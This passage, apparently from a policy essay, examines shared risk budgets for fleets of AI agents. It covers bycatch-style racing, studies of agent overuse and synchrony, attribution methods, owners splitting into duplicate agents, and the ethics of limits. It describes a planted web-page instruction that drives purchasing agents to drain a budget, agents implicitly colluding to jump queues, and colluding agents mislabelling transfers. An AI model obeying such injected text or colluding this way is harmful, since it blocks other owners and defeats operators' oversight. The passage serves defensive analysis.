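In Abbott and Wilen's simulation, five boats were enough for bycatch alone to close the season, which left some of the fish quota unused. With twelve boats, every captain fished at the maximum rate. They deliberately chose favourable conditions, including fairly clean gear, a generous bycatch quota and a high cost of discarding unwanted fish. In the version they published three years later, *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas*, they again found that shared quotas generally lead to shorter seasons, more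 discards and a smaller catch of the target fish.

Cleaner gear often failed to lengthen the season in the model. Each fish caught came with less bycatch, so captains fished faster. Only a large improvement, combined with the physical limit on how fast boats can fish, gave some of the larger fleets a longer season. The same could happen with safer AI agents. If an improvement means each action uses half as much of the budget, owners may use the extra room to act sooner and more often, and the budget may run out just as early.

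The model assumes identical boats, well-informed captains and perfect monitoring, so it shows what the incentives lead to but not how large the effect is at sea. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* cites earlier research showing the same pattern, in which fleet-wide caps can start a race that increases bycatch rates and reduces the catch of the target species.

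Racing could also increase the actual loss without increasing the total recorded in a safety budget. Regulators in the model count the bycatch itself, whereas the irreversibility budget charges an estimate for each type of action. It charges 52 cents on the dollar for both a hurried purchase and a careful one, even if the hurried one is harder to return.

### Overuse and accidental synchrony in AI agents

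Agents can exhaust a shared resource in several ways, including racing, overuse and accidental synchrony. In racing, an agent acts early because it expects others to take what is left, and it would wait if its share were safe. In overuse, agents together take more than the resource can sustain. In accidental synchrony, agents make the same choice at the same moment because they reason alike from the same information.

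In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that agents clearly overused a shared energy reserve. In each run, four copies of one small model from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family each represented a household. Every household had surplus energy by day and needed power at night. Its agent could store energy in a private battery, reduce demand, or add to or draw from the reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own household's service running and gave the agents no way to communicate.

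The reserve grew fastest at an intermediate level, as a fish stock does. For example, if a reserve of size S with a capacity of 100 grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) per round, it gains 10 units when half full but only 6.4 when a fifth full. Taking too much therefore reduces what the group can take later.

All three model families preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed the fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drew the reserve down too far. At 20%, the agents' early requests ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times the fastest renewal rate, depending on the family. By rounds five to seven, the average reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest, and the households later lost service as a result.

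Competition alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish but forward-looking households would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The agents behaved more like households that cared much less about the future. Such an agent might spend a safety budget early even if no rival could take its share, and an observer could mistake that for racing.

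A budget that renews in full each day avoids part of the problem, because heavy use on Monday doesn't shrink Tuesday's headroom. The check before each action also keeps total use from exceeding the cap. The energy result matters more for budgets that operators reduce after a bad period.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested how agents repeatedly request a resource with fixed capacity. In each round, each agent in a group of three or four decided whether to request one unit, without seeing the others' current choices. A request earned a point if total demand stayed within capacity and lost a point if it didn't. Staying out earned a point only when the others overloaded the system. The study included 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with models that are now old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the larger group.

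Groups of larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Three agents that each made a request at random one time in three, with one unit available, would have overloaded it in 25.9% of rounds. Four agents that each made a request at random half the time, with two units available, would have done so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute the difference to the agents' similar reasoning, which leads them to draw the same conclusion from the same recent history and make the same choice.

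Those random benchmarks are demanding because they are based on agents that act for the system's benefit rather than their own score. Under the experiment's scoring, three selfish agents choosing independently would each settle on requesting half the time, which overloads a single unit in 50% of rounds. Four such agents sharing two units would overload them in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did roughly as badly as independent selfish players would, and the larger ones did worse. The comparison by size is uncertain because other settings also differed between the runs.

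### Nine agents and one idle server

The clearest evidence of synchrony comes from much newer models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a choice between a large server that could process six jobs per round and a small one that could process two. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline.

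In one test, sixteen agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose between a large and a small server, and saw how many requests each had received in the previous round. All sixteen first chose the large server, which processed six jobs and rejected ten. All ten rejected agents then moved to the small server, which could take only two. The eight it rejected returned to the large one. This happened in all twelve groups. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried the large server again instead of all switching together, and the jobs finished sooner.

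In the main test, the large server had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left and saw a record of a successful request at the large server. They could have finished eight jobs by using both servers. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose the large server, finished six jobs and left the small one idle. A single agent that chose the small server would have been certain to finish its job, instead of having a six in nine chance.

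The agents had identical instructions and information, so they all tended to choose the large server. They couldn't see each other's choices, so they weren't copying anyone or trying to get in first. Telling Haiku how many agents remained made no difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite divided its requests but sent too many to the small server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number without saying what it was for. When the agents in a group had different numbers, Sol groups finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini groups finished 7.25 instead of about 5. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. The numbers hardly affected Haiku and Luna. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 had to use the small server and the rest the large one. The rule helped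 because every agent followed it, and the groups finished 7.46 jobs on average.

An operator could use the same method to spread requests over the day by giving each agent a different random starting time. This would help when agents crowd together by accident, but it wouldn't stop a race, because an agent with a late starting time would still have a reason to ignore it. The operator would have to enforce the times or protect some headroom for the agents that go last.

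### Paying to jump the queue

The closest thing to deliberate racing is a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing hours and can pay a fee for a guaranteed place ahead of others. Huang and colleagues report that two agents can come to favour each other and delay the rest without any explicit agreement, so that the same agents repeatedly get the cheap hours. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to prevent such strategies when the rules still rewarded them.

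This behaviour is strategic, unlike the crowding at the servers. But the designers gave agents the option to buy a better place, and an agent may use it simply to get the cheaper hours. To race, an agent would have to accept a worse result for its own task in order to act before the others, and the simulation doesn't offer that choice.

Some evidence, though, suggests that agents won't race for headroom. Heng's teams of agents made fewer calls when they could see how much of their shared allowance they had used, although those agents had no rivals.

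### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether agents learn to spend early under a shared cap, and apparently no other study has either. An experiment could closely follow the design of the fishing laboratory. Four agents with separate owners would each have one task per day, worth $10 at noon and less in the morning, and the shared budget would cover only two of the four tasks. A check before each action would prevent spending over the cap. The experiment would run for many days, and each agent would keep a record of earlier days, because an agent may start to race only after it has found the budget empty.

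The researchers would compare three arrangements using the same agents. The first would have enough headroom for everybody. The second would have a scarce budget and serve requests in order of arrival. The third would have the same scarce budget but pick two agents at random each morning and let them act whenever they liked. Agents that merely think alike would all act at noon when headroom is plentiful. Impatient agents would act in the morning under every arrangement. If agents acted early only when headroom was scarce and arrival order decided who got it, racing would be the most likely explanation.

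The test would be more informative if it varied the cost of haste. With four agents and room for two tasks, racing is the best choice whatever the others do when haste costs less than $5, so agents that understand the game should race at $2. At $8, they have no reason to race as long as they expect the others to wait. If they raced equally often at both costs, they would be responding to scarcity itself rather than to the incentives.

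The experiment should also vary what owners tell their agents. A model that never raced unprompted would still race if its instructions said to reserve headroom as soon as the budget renews, and an owner can write that instruction in one sentence. The human evidence may therefore be a better guide than how agents behave without such instructions. Boat owners raced under common quotas because racing was profitable, and companies that set up agents will have the same incentive.

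### Bursts from a shared trigger

Agents can use up a budget suddenly without racing or even knowing that the budget exists. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's study, the danger arose when many agents received the same prompt to act. Planted instructions led 84% of a fleet on average to take the same outside action, and 48% even in the least uniform of the 35 cases. Individual agents showed no sign of bursts on their own. Only 22% of their tool calls had an outside effect, and these usually came near the end of a task.

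Such a burst can also make each action more harmful than its charge implies. The purchasing company's charge of 52 cents on the dollar assumes that buyers can usually recover most of what they paid. If many agents try to return goods to the same supplier at once, the average loss might rise from 25 cents on the dollar to 75. A $250,000 budget filled entirely with such orders would allow about $481,000 of purchases, and the company would lose about $361,000 on them.

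Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a burst of fifty time steps with this lower recovery. Losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no overrun. Raising the charge during the burst solved the problem only if the system detected the burst almost immediately. With a detection delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector.

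The operator therefore can't rely on noticing a burst and then correcting the charges. It could set higher charges in advance for actions that many agents are likely to take together, though this would block more of those actions on ordinary days. It could also limit how much headroom the group may use in any few minutes. That would give a detector time to work, but agents would again have an incentive to be first within each interval.

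### Draining the budget on purpose

A shared budget gives an attacker a new target, because using up the headroom makes the system block everyone else. The attacker can do this without stealing anything or causing any of the harm that the budget limits. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call this reservation denial-of-service, after the attacks that overload a website with traffic so that real visitors can't reach it.

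A competitor might use up headroom to stop a rival's agents during an important sale. A thief might do it to delay an agent that needs headroom to cancel a fraudulent payment. The attack can cost almost nothing, because a reservation uses headroom even if the agent never completes the action. The attacker can reserve, cancel and reserve again without the drawbacks of rushed action that an honest company faces when it races.

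The attacker may not need agents of its own. Suppose it plants an instruction on a supplier's web page that tells purchasing agents to reserve headroom for a typical order. If 84% of the 50 agents obey, 42 of them will request $7,800 each, for a total of $327,600. The first 32 requests will use nearly all of the $250,000 budget.

Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget does little against this attack, because 42 agents could still claim more than twice the budget. Separate sub-budgets work better if the instruction reaches only one workflow or one owner's agents, because the others keep their own headroom. They offer less protection if every owner's agents read the same page.

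An attacker can also try to use up the extra approvals that a human authority may grant. In the purchasing simulation, 42 compromised agents making one request each could take most of the 50 available approvals. The operator could instead set aside some headroom that agents may use only for actions that reduce risk, such as stopping a payment or closing a security hole. A registry outside the agents' control would have to specify which actions qualify, or the attacker would label its requests as urgent repairs.

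Forty sudden reservations look much the same in the ledger whether the agents are racing for headroom, obeying a planted instruction or responding to a real price alert. The operator can limit the damage without knowing the motive by imposing the same waiting period on any agent whose reservations keep expiring unused.

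## Can risk be traced to an agent, and an agent to its owner?

An operator can impose a waiting period without knowing why an agent keeps reserving headroom. To apply almost any other rule, the operator needs to know how much risk each action adds and who owns the agent.

Every way of dividing a risk budget depends on measuring risk. To restrict the agents that caused the risk, the operator must know how much each one contributed. Under first come, first served, it must estimate the risk of each action to know when the budget is full. Proportional and equal shares divide units of risk, and a price applies to each unit. Ownership matters because new agents are easy to create. An owner with ten agents can take ten places in a queue, enter a lottery ten times or collect ten free allowances, and it can abandon an agent that owes a penalty. Only a blanket limit avoids both problems, because an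 operator that stops every agent until tomorrow doesn't have to know which ones were dangerous or who owns them.

### Dividing a loss that agents cause together

When each action does separate damage, an agent's contribution is the damage from its actions. When agents cause a loss together, the two standard ways of dividing it can produce different shares.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, imagines the agents joining one at a time. An agent's share is the amount by which the loss rises when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) is the loss that a group S would cause on its own, and S contains the agents that joined before agent i, then

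shareᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

These shares always add up to the loss that the whole group causes.

*Marginal shares*, also known as Euler shares in finance, start from the full group. The method measures how fast the total risk R changes when agent i does slightly more, and multiplies that rate by xᵢ, the amount the agent does:

shareᵢ = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ.

*Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) reviews several arguments for dividing a firm's risk capital this way, including the practical one that the shares add up to the total. It also cites a study that found insurers don't need to divide their capital at all. The shares add up only if doubling every amount exactly doubles the risk, a condition given in *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018).

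The standard deviation, a common measure of how much losses vary, meets this condition. Suppose two agents' losses vary independently, with standard deviations of $3,000 and $4,000. Their combined standard deviation is $5,000, and their marginal shares are $1,800 and $3,200. If both agents then follow the same price alert, so that their losses rise and fall together, the combined figure becomes $7,000 and the shares become $3,000 and $4,000. The first agent's share has grown by two thirds, although its own losses vary no more than before.

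The condition fails when harm occurs only above a threshold. Suppose agents P, Q and R send loads of 50, 30 and 20 units to a shared payment system that crashes when its total load exceeds 60 units, and a crash costs $600.

| Method | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $400 | $100 | $100 | $600 |
| Marginal shares | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Aumann–Shapley | $300 | $180 | $120 | $600 |

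P takes the load past 60 in four of the six orders. In the other two, P comes first and the next agent to join causes the crash. P's Shapley share is therefore four sixths of the loss. The marginal shares are zero because the load is at 100, so the system would still crash if any agent did slightly less. At a load of exactly 60, one more unit from any agent would cost $600. Marginal shares can help an agent decide whether to do a little more or less, but they are no use for dividing the loss from this crash.

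The Aumann–Shapley method combines the two ideas. It scales all three agents up from zero in fixed proportions and adds up each one's marginal contributions along the way. The system crashes when the agents reach 60% of their full size. At that point P supplies half the load, so it is assigned half the loss.

The three methods agree in the case described earlier, where the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units. Each unit then adds $3 of expected loss, so all three give $150, $90 and $60.

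An owner's share under the Shapley value also depends on how many agents the owner runs. Suppose P's owner replaces P with two agents that send 25 units each. Any three of the four agents can now crash the system, but no two can, so each bears a quarter of the loss. P's owner pays $300 instead of $400, while the owners of Q and R pay $150 each instead of $100. The Aumann–Shapley method charges P's owner $300 either way. An operator that uses the Shapley value must therefore know who owns each agent before it can calculate anyone's share.

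The calculation is difficult for large fleets because even fifty agents can form more than a quadrillion groups. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to attribute a threshold-crossing event to the agents' individual actions, and estimates that value from random samples. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Aumann–Shapley method instead and handles a million agents in milliseconds. It also reports that small panels of the most visible agents gave different answers from the full system. Rescaling a panel's results is guaranteed to correct this only if the outcome is linear, and a crash is not linear. An operator therefore can't safely study its thirty largest agents and scale up the result.

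A whole loss can be divided among agents even when nobody can fairly be blamed for part of it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that in some groups of humans and AI agents, responsibility for an outcome cannot be fully and fairly assigned. In its model, only those who affected an outcome can be responsible for it, and nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee it. At least one share must be substantial, and the shares must total 100%. When humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop, they can foresee less as the AI agents become more autonomous. If the least autonomous AI agent in a loop of three scores 0.8 out of 1 for autonomy, each member can bear at most 20% of the responsibility, which leaves 40% with nobody. In a loop of three, some responsibility is left over whenever that score is above two thirds.

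The theorem depends on limiting responsibility to risks an agent could foresee. A charge for headroom doesn't need that limit, because an owner can be made to pay for risks its agent couldn't foresee, as under strict liability for blasting rock.

### Finding the agent at fault in a failed task

All three methods require the operator to know what would have happened if some agents had done less or nothing. Nobody can observe that, so someone has to infer it from records. Researchers have tested AI models on the similar problem of identifying which agent is at fault when a team of agents fails at a task.

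The best-known test, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. For each run, a model must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that early results for finding the step were near random.

Models have improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the team's final answer through the points where one agent passed work to another, so the model looking for the error reads mainly the steps that fed into the result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the correct answer to the task, the method found the right agent in 69.6% of runs and the right step in 46.2%. When the same model was given the whole record at once, it found the right agent almost as often (65.8%), but the right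 step in only 28.3% of runs.

*BLADE* (2026) checks how each agent used the information it received, for example whether it misread a source or treated a guess as a fact. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with fuller records, including the instructions and messages each agent had received. The table shows the accuracy of the main method in each test.

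| Test | Failed runs | Model sees the correct answer | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, LongRCA | 1,140 | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| *BLADE*, average of five sets | 1,228 | No | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |

If an operator used the best of these methods to choose which agent to suspend, about three in ten suspensions would fall on the wrong agent. On LongRCA, whose records average 156 steps, almost half would. Agents that share a budget all day would leave much longer records.

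The high step score for *BLADE* comes partly from tests on errors that researchers planted. Three of its five test sets come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by repeating a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting one failure. On one agent system, *BLADE* found 80.9% of the planted errors but only 31.0% of the naturally occurring ones. Run length probably explains part of this gap, because accuracy on planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Real failures may also have more than the one cause built into each planted failure.

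Accuracy also depends heavily on access to records. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for identifying the agent and 17% for identifying the step. They judged that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be settled reliably from the agents' outputs alone. Operators will probably face this problem whenever agents have separate owners, since few companies would let a rival's platform read their agents' instructions.

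Even people with the full record disagree about which steps failed. When In and colleagues asked three experts to mark the failing steps in 289 runs, the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. In and colleagues conclude that tests with a single right answer make models look worse than they are. This is reassuring for someone debugging a system, who can look into several possible causes, but less so for an owner facing a penalty, because another expert might have blamed a different agent.

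Some of the disagreement is about responsibility rather than facts. If one agent invents a figure and the agent assigned to check it lets it through, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the team could still have recovered before the check failed. A court or an insurer might well blame the agent that invented the figure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a record also can't separate a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and run it again. Chen and colleagues tried reruns, which raised their step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

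Restoring a system exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made all 24 match. Even before this fix, copies restored from the same state matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The differences never changed the final score in these tests, but they could matter more when a model chooses each next step. Outside a test system, nobody can restore conditions such as a supplier's stock or yesterday's market price.

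A shared safety budget requires less investigation than this, because its ledger records the charge for each action before the action takes place. The operator doesn't have to work out afterward which agent used the budget, but does have to make sure the charges are accurate.

### When the charge is wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler put errors into the charges of their simulated purchasing fleet. When they halved every charge, losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 32% of runs, so about two days in three would end with no sign that the charges were wrong. Losses stayed within the tolerance that often because the correct charge has a wide safety margin. At 26 cents on the dollar instead of 52, a full budget of $250,000 covers about $962,000 of purchases. With an average loss of 25 cents on the dollar, the expected total loss is about $240,000, just under the tolerance.

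Charges that are too high are noticed sooner because owners complain. When charges were four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that doubtful charges should err on the high side. This is sensible for safety, but the owners of blocked agents bear the loss, and the operator may feel little pressure to correct charges that are too high.

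An error in one agent's charge also changes how much risk the others are allowed to create. In the earlier example, agents A, B, C and D share a budget of 100 units. Suppose the ledger charges C only 30 units for an action that carries 60. After A, B and C have acted, the ledger shows 30 units left. If D uses them for part of its task, the group creates 130 units of risk while the ledger shows 100.

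The choice of risk measure can hide danger even when the data are perfect. Since the charge covers only 95 cases out of 100, an action with a 4% chance of losing $100,000 has a charge of zero. Fifty agents could each take such an action without using any of the budget, and if the risks were independent, there would be an 87% chance of at least one loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst cases. For this action, the average loss over the worst 5 cases in 100 is $80,000, so it would use a large part of the budget.

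Separate charges for different types of action are worth the trouble. In a fleet that mixed refundable and final transactions, they let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, with the same safety. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the types were more alike. But separate charges also give attackers a reason to mislabel their actions. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million instead of $459,000, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. To mislabel actions, attackers would have to deceive or corrupt the registry that assigns the labels. The operator must therefore trust the registry, as well as its auditors, the pricing service, the software that connects each tool, and the record of who owns which agent.

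A shared trigger is harder to guard against. Each charge may be right on an ordinary day but too low during a burst, as in the simulation where buyers could recover much less than usual. Raising the charges during a burst also changes how the risk is divided among agents. Suppose one order would lose $4,000 on its own, but two would lose $12,000 together because both buyers would try to return goods to the same supplier. If the charge rises as orders arrive, the first order uses $4,000 of headroom and the second uses $8,000. The Shapley value would assign $6,000 to each. To charge that from the start, the operator would have to know that the second order was coming. If it never came, the first order would have used $2,000 too much headroom. A system that checks each action before it happens therefore tends to burden late agents with risks that early ones helped create.

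### One owner with several agents

Even perfect charges don't stop an owner from splitting, that is, running several agents or dividing an action to get a larger share. Suppose A, B and C still ask for 10, 30 and 60 units, and D's owner still wants 100 but divides the request among more agents. The table shows how many units D's owner receives in total.

| D's requests | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
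|---|---|---|---|
| One agent asking for 100 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Two agents asking for 50 each | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Four agents asking for 25 each | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If D's owner divides its request between two agents, the equal-awards rule still gives A 10 units and gives the other four agents 22.5 each. D's owner gains 15 units, half from B and half from C. The proportional rule gives D's owner half of its total request, however the owner divides it among agents.

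By contrast, an agent that asks for more than it needs gets a larger grant under the proportional rule but not under equal awards, as shown earlier. An operator that can't identify owners therefore has to choose which kind of cheating to leave possible.

Under equal losses, applicants receive less if they split and more if they merge. If B and C apply separately, B receives nothing and C receives 30 units. If they apply as one agent asking for 90, they receive 45, so two companies could gain by pretending to be one.

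In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, splitting an action into any number of calls doesn't help attackers, because the charge depends on the money at risk, not the number of calls. This protects the cap, but an owner with many agents can still take most of the budget.

Fernandez measured that advantage. One owner ran eight duplicate agents alongside four honest agents belonging to two other owners. With a limit on each agent, the duplicating owner received 66.7% of the permitted actions. With a limit on each owner, it received 33.3%, an equal share among the three owners. Increasing the number of duplicates to sixteen raised its share to 80% under the per-agent limit but did not change it under the per-owner limit.

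The proof compares a quota per agent with a quota per owner. If each of N agents may take k actions, an owner with m agents may take mk of the Nk actions available, or m/N of the total. An owner with eight of twelve agents may therefore take two thirds of the actions. If each of M owners has the same quota instead, no owner can take more than 1/M of the total, however many agents it runs. The experiment confirms that the software follows this arithmetic but adds little other evidence.

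Fernandez also proves that a rule that ignores ownership can't guarantee owners equal shares. This is consistent with the proportional rule's resistance to splitting, because that rule doesn't aim for equal shares. Whether owners of very different sizes should have equal shares is a separate question.

An unequal division can also make an innocent agent look suspicious. In Fernandez's model, an agent with extra access reaches situations it would rarely meet otherwise, so its mix of actions changes. A monitor that looks for changes in behaviour may report a problem even though the agent still responds to each situation as it did before. An investigator should therefore check how much access an agent had before concluding that something is wrong with it.

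### Knowing who the owner is

Limits on owners work only if the operator knows which agents belong to whom. Fernandez assumes a fixed set of agents and a stable, known list of their owners. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assume the system has verified every account holder's identity. Both leave out the hardest part, which is tracing agents to an owner who wants to exceed the limit and so has good reason to hide the connection.

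A basic identity system would give each registered owner a secret digital key. The owner would use it to sign a certificate for each of its agents, and the ledger would reject any request without a valid certificate. All the owner's agents would then draw on one account. The signature shows whose key authorised the agent, but not whether the owner wanted the action. If a planted instruction makes the agent buy something, the purchase still uses headroom in the owner's account.

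The owner can respond by registering a second company. In Fernandez's example, this would raise the number of apparent owners from three to four and that owner's share from a third to a half. To prevent this, the operator has to find out who controls each company. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies that trade in financial markets, is a partial model. Its register also records many parent companies. But ownership can be hard to classify. Two subsidiaries with the same parent may have separate managers and customers, and an investment fund may own 30% of several rivals.

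A fee per agent would discourage splitting without identifying anyone. If D's owner values headroom at $2 per unit, the 15 extra units it gains under equal awards are worth $30 a day, so a daily fee above $30 per agent would make the second agent unprofitable. But the same fee would cost the company with fifty purchasing agents more than $1,500 a day, even though it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Selling all the headroom at a single price per unit works better, because two agents that buy 50 units each pay the same as one that buys 100.

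Identifying owners also reduces their privacy. A ledger with real names would record when each company acts and how much it puts at risk. A competitor that saw a manufacturer reserve a lot of headroom for contracts with one supplier could guess the manufacturer's plans. The operator might itself be a competitor if it runs its own agents. For individuals, the record could include payments to a clinic or a divorce lawyer. Public lists of owners raise similar concerns. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that let any member of the public look up who ultimately owns a company, because it interfered too much with privacy and data protection.

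However, the operator may not need owners' names to apply limits per owner. It only has to know which agents have the same owner. A separate registrar could check each owner's identity and give all of that owner's agents the same alias, which would change each budget period. The operator would see the alias and the charges, and the registrar would see the name but not the actions. They would combine their records only after serious harm, under rules agreed in advance.

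Changing the alias every day protects privacy but erases the owner's record. The operator could not give priority to an owner it refused yesterday, carry over saved credits or slow down an owner whose reservations keep expiring. A permanent alias allows all of this, but over several months a company's pattern of activity may reveal who it is. Changing aliases once a month would be a compromise, although an owner could still misbehave just before a change.

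Some owners will be unable or unwilling to register. The operator could put all unregistered agents in one pool and treat the pool as a single owner. Someone who created more unregistered agents would then take headroom only from others in the pool, not from registered owners. But an honest person who wants to stay anonymous would have to share a small allowance with whoever creates the most duplicates.

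## Who may impose a shared limit, and what is owed to those it blocks?

A shared limit can force an honest owner to share a small allowance with strangers. Whether the operator has the right to impose such a limit depends partly on whose losses the operator has to justify.

### Whose complaint counts

D's owner has the most obvious complaint when the system refuses D. The owner loses lawful business and can usually point to a contract, a cost and a deadline.

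The people the task would have served can lose more. If D orders drugs for a free clinic, the refusal may mean that the clinic loses $200 and a patient misses a week's treatment. The patient never accepted the operator's terms, doesn't know that the budget exists and can't switch to another platform. An operator that deals only with owners will tend to overlook such losses. It can reduce them by arranging in advance to give these tasks a guaranteed minimum or high priority.

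Outsiders can also complain about the size of the budget. Suppose all four owners agree to raise it from 100 units to 150. The people who bear the extra 50 units of risk had no vote. The owners can agree among themselves how to divide the budget, but their agreement doesn't settle how much risk they may impose on others.

The agent could have a complaint of its own only if a refusal can make things worse for it, not just for its users. Most philosophers who discuss the matter think this requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some think it might be enough for the agent to have aims of its own and be able to reflect on them. Either way, the refused action would also have to matter to the agent, since even a sentient agent may not mind being told to wait. We would also need to know whether the complaint belongs to one running copy or to the model behind thousands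 of them. If every copy counted separately, an owner could multiply the complaints by starting more copies.

No accepted test shows whether any current system meets these conditions. An agent's protest is poor evidence that it does, because models learn to write from human text and an owner can instruct an agent to protest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses words such as "planning" and "negotiating" for patterns of behaviour, and states that they are not meant to imply understanding, intent or moral agency. This choice of words proves nothing about sentience, but an operator can sensibly adopt the same reading as a working assumption. A court could still give agents legal standing for practical reasons, as Leibo and colleagues propose, but an agent's complaint would then be a legal means of pursuing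 somebody else's interest.

### Four grounds for binding those who did no wrong

Consent is the simplest ground for imposing a shared limit. D's owner accepted terms of use that let the operator refuse requests when the budget runs out, so it can't object when the operator refuses one. The philosopher David Hume made the classic objection in 1748. He wrote that a poor peasant does not consent to a government by staying in the country, any more than a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Terms of use raise a similar doubt when every platform offers the same ones or the operator can rewrite them at will. Consent carries more weight if the owner could go elsewhere, knew roughly how often refusals happen, and can leave before a new rule takes effect. Even then, it binds only the owner, not the clinic's patients.

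The second ground, fair play, needs no promise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls took up the idea and, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), added that the arrangement must be just and that the person must have willingly accepted its benefits. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident spends one day a year entertaining the others. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you owed the neighbours nothing, because they can't create a debt by giving you something you never asked for. Rawls's condition of willing acceptance answers much of this objection, but it also exempts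 anyone who received the benefit without willingly accepting it.

Under Hart's fair-play argument, whether D owes it to the others to accept a shared budget depends on whether the sacrifices even out. If the four agents take turns at being last, D has benefited from the others' restraint on three days and owes them the same on the fourth. If a slow connection puts D last every day, the others have never held back for D, and the argument gives them no claim on it. The owners must also benefit from the cap. A cap that keeps a shared payment system from crashing helps all four owners, but one that protects only strangers gives them no benefit to reciprocate. The strangers' right not to be endangered would then have to justify the limit.

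A public authority can impose a rule on people who neither agreed to it nor gained from it. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended this power by arguing that an authority is legitimate where people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. The operator of a ledger seems to qualify, since it sees the agents' combined actions while each agent sees only its own. But David Estlund pointed out that knowing better does not give anyone authority over others. A private company with an excellent ledger has no mandate to govern its competitors. A regulator may have one, but only within its borders and for the harms its statute covers.

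Necessity, the fourth ground, allows someone to override another person's rights in an emergency. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw the ship against the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner must still pay for the damage to the dock. The main objection is that whoever invokes necessity usually judges whether it applies. It is therefore convincing only if the danger is serious, no milder measure would work, and somebody else can soon check both points. Necessity also lasts only as long as the emergency, so it can't justify a budget that blocks agents on ordinary days.

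### From one fleet to the open internet

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations join a shared framework. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The table applies the four grounds to these tiers.

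| Ground | One owner's fleet | Platform with many customers | Unconnected organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner limits itself | Good if customers know the rule and can leave | Covers access to one company's system, not a common total |
| Fair play | Adds nothing | Good if refusals even out and members benefit | Weak until organisations join a scheme |
| Public authority | Matters if outsiders bear the risk | Can set or check the size of the cap | The only basis for a total that binds everyone |
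| Necessity | Adds nothing against the owner's own agents | Supports short emergency stops | Supports short stops by whoever is in danger |

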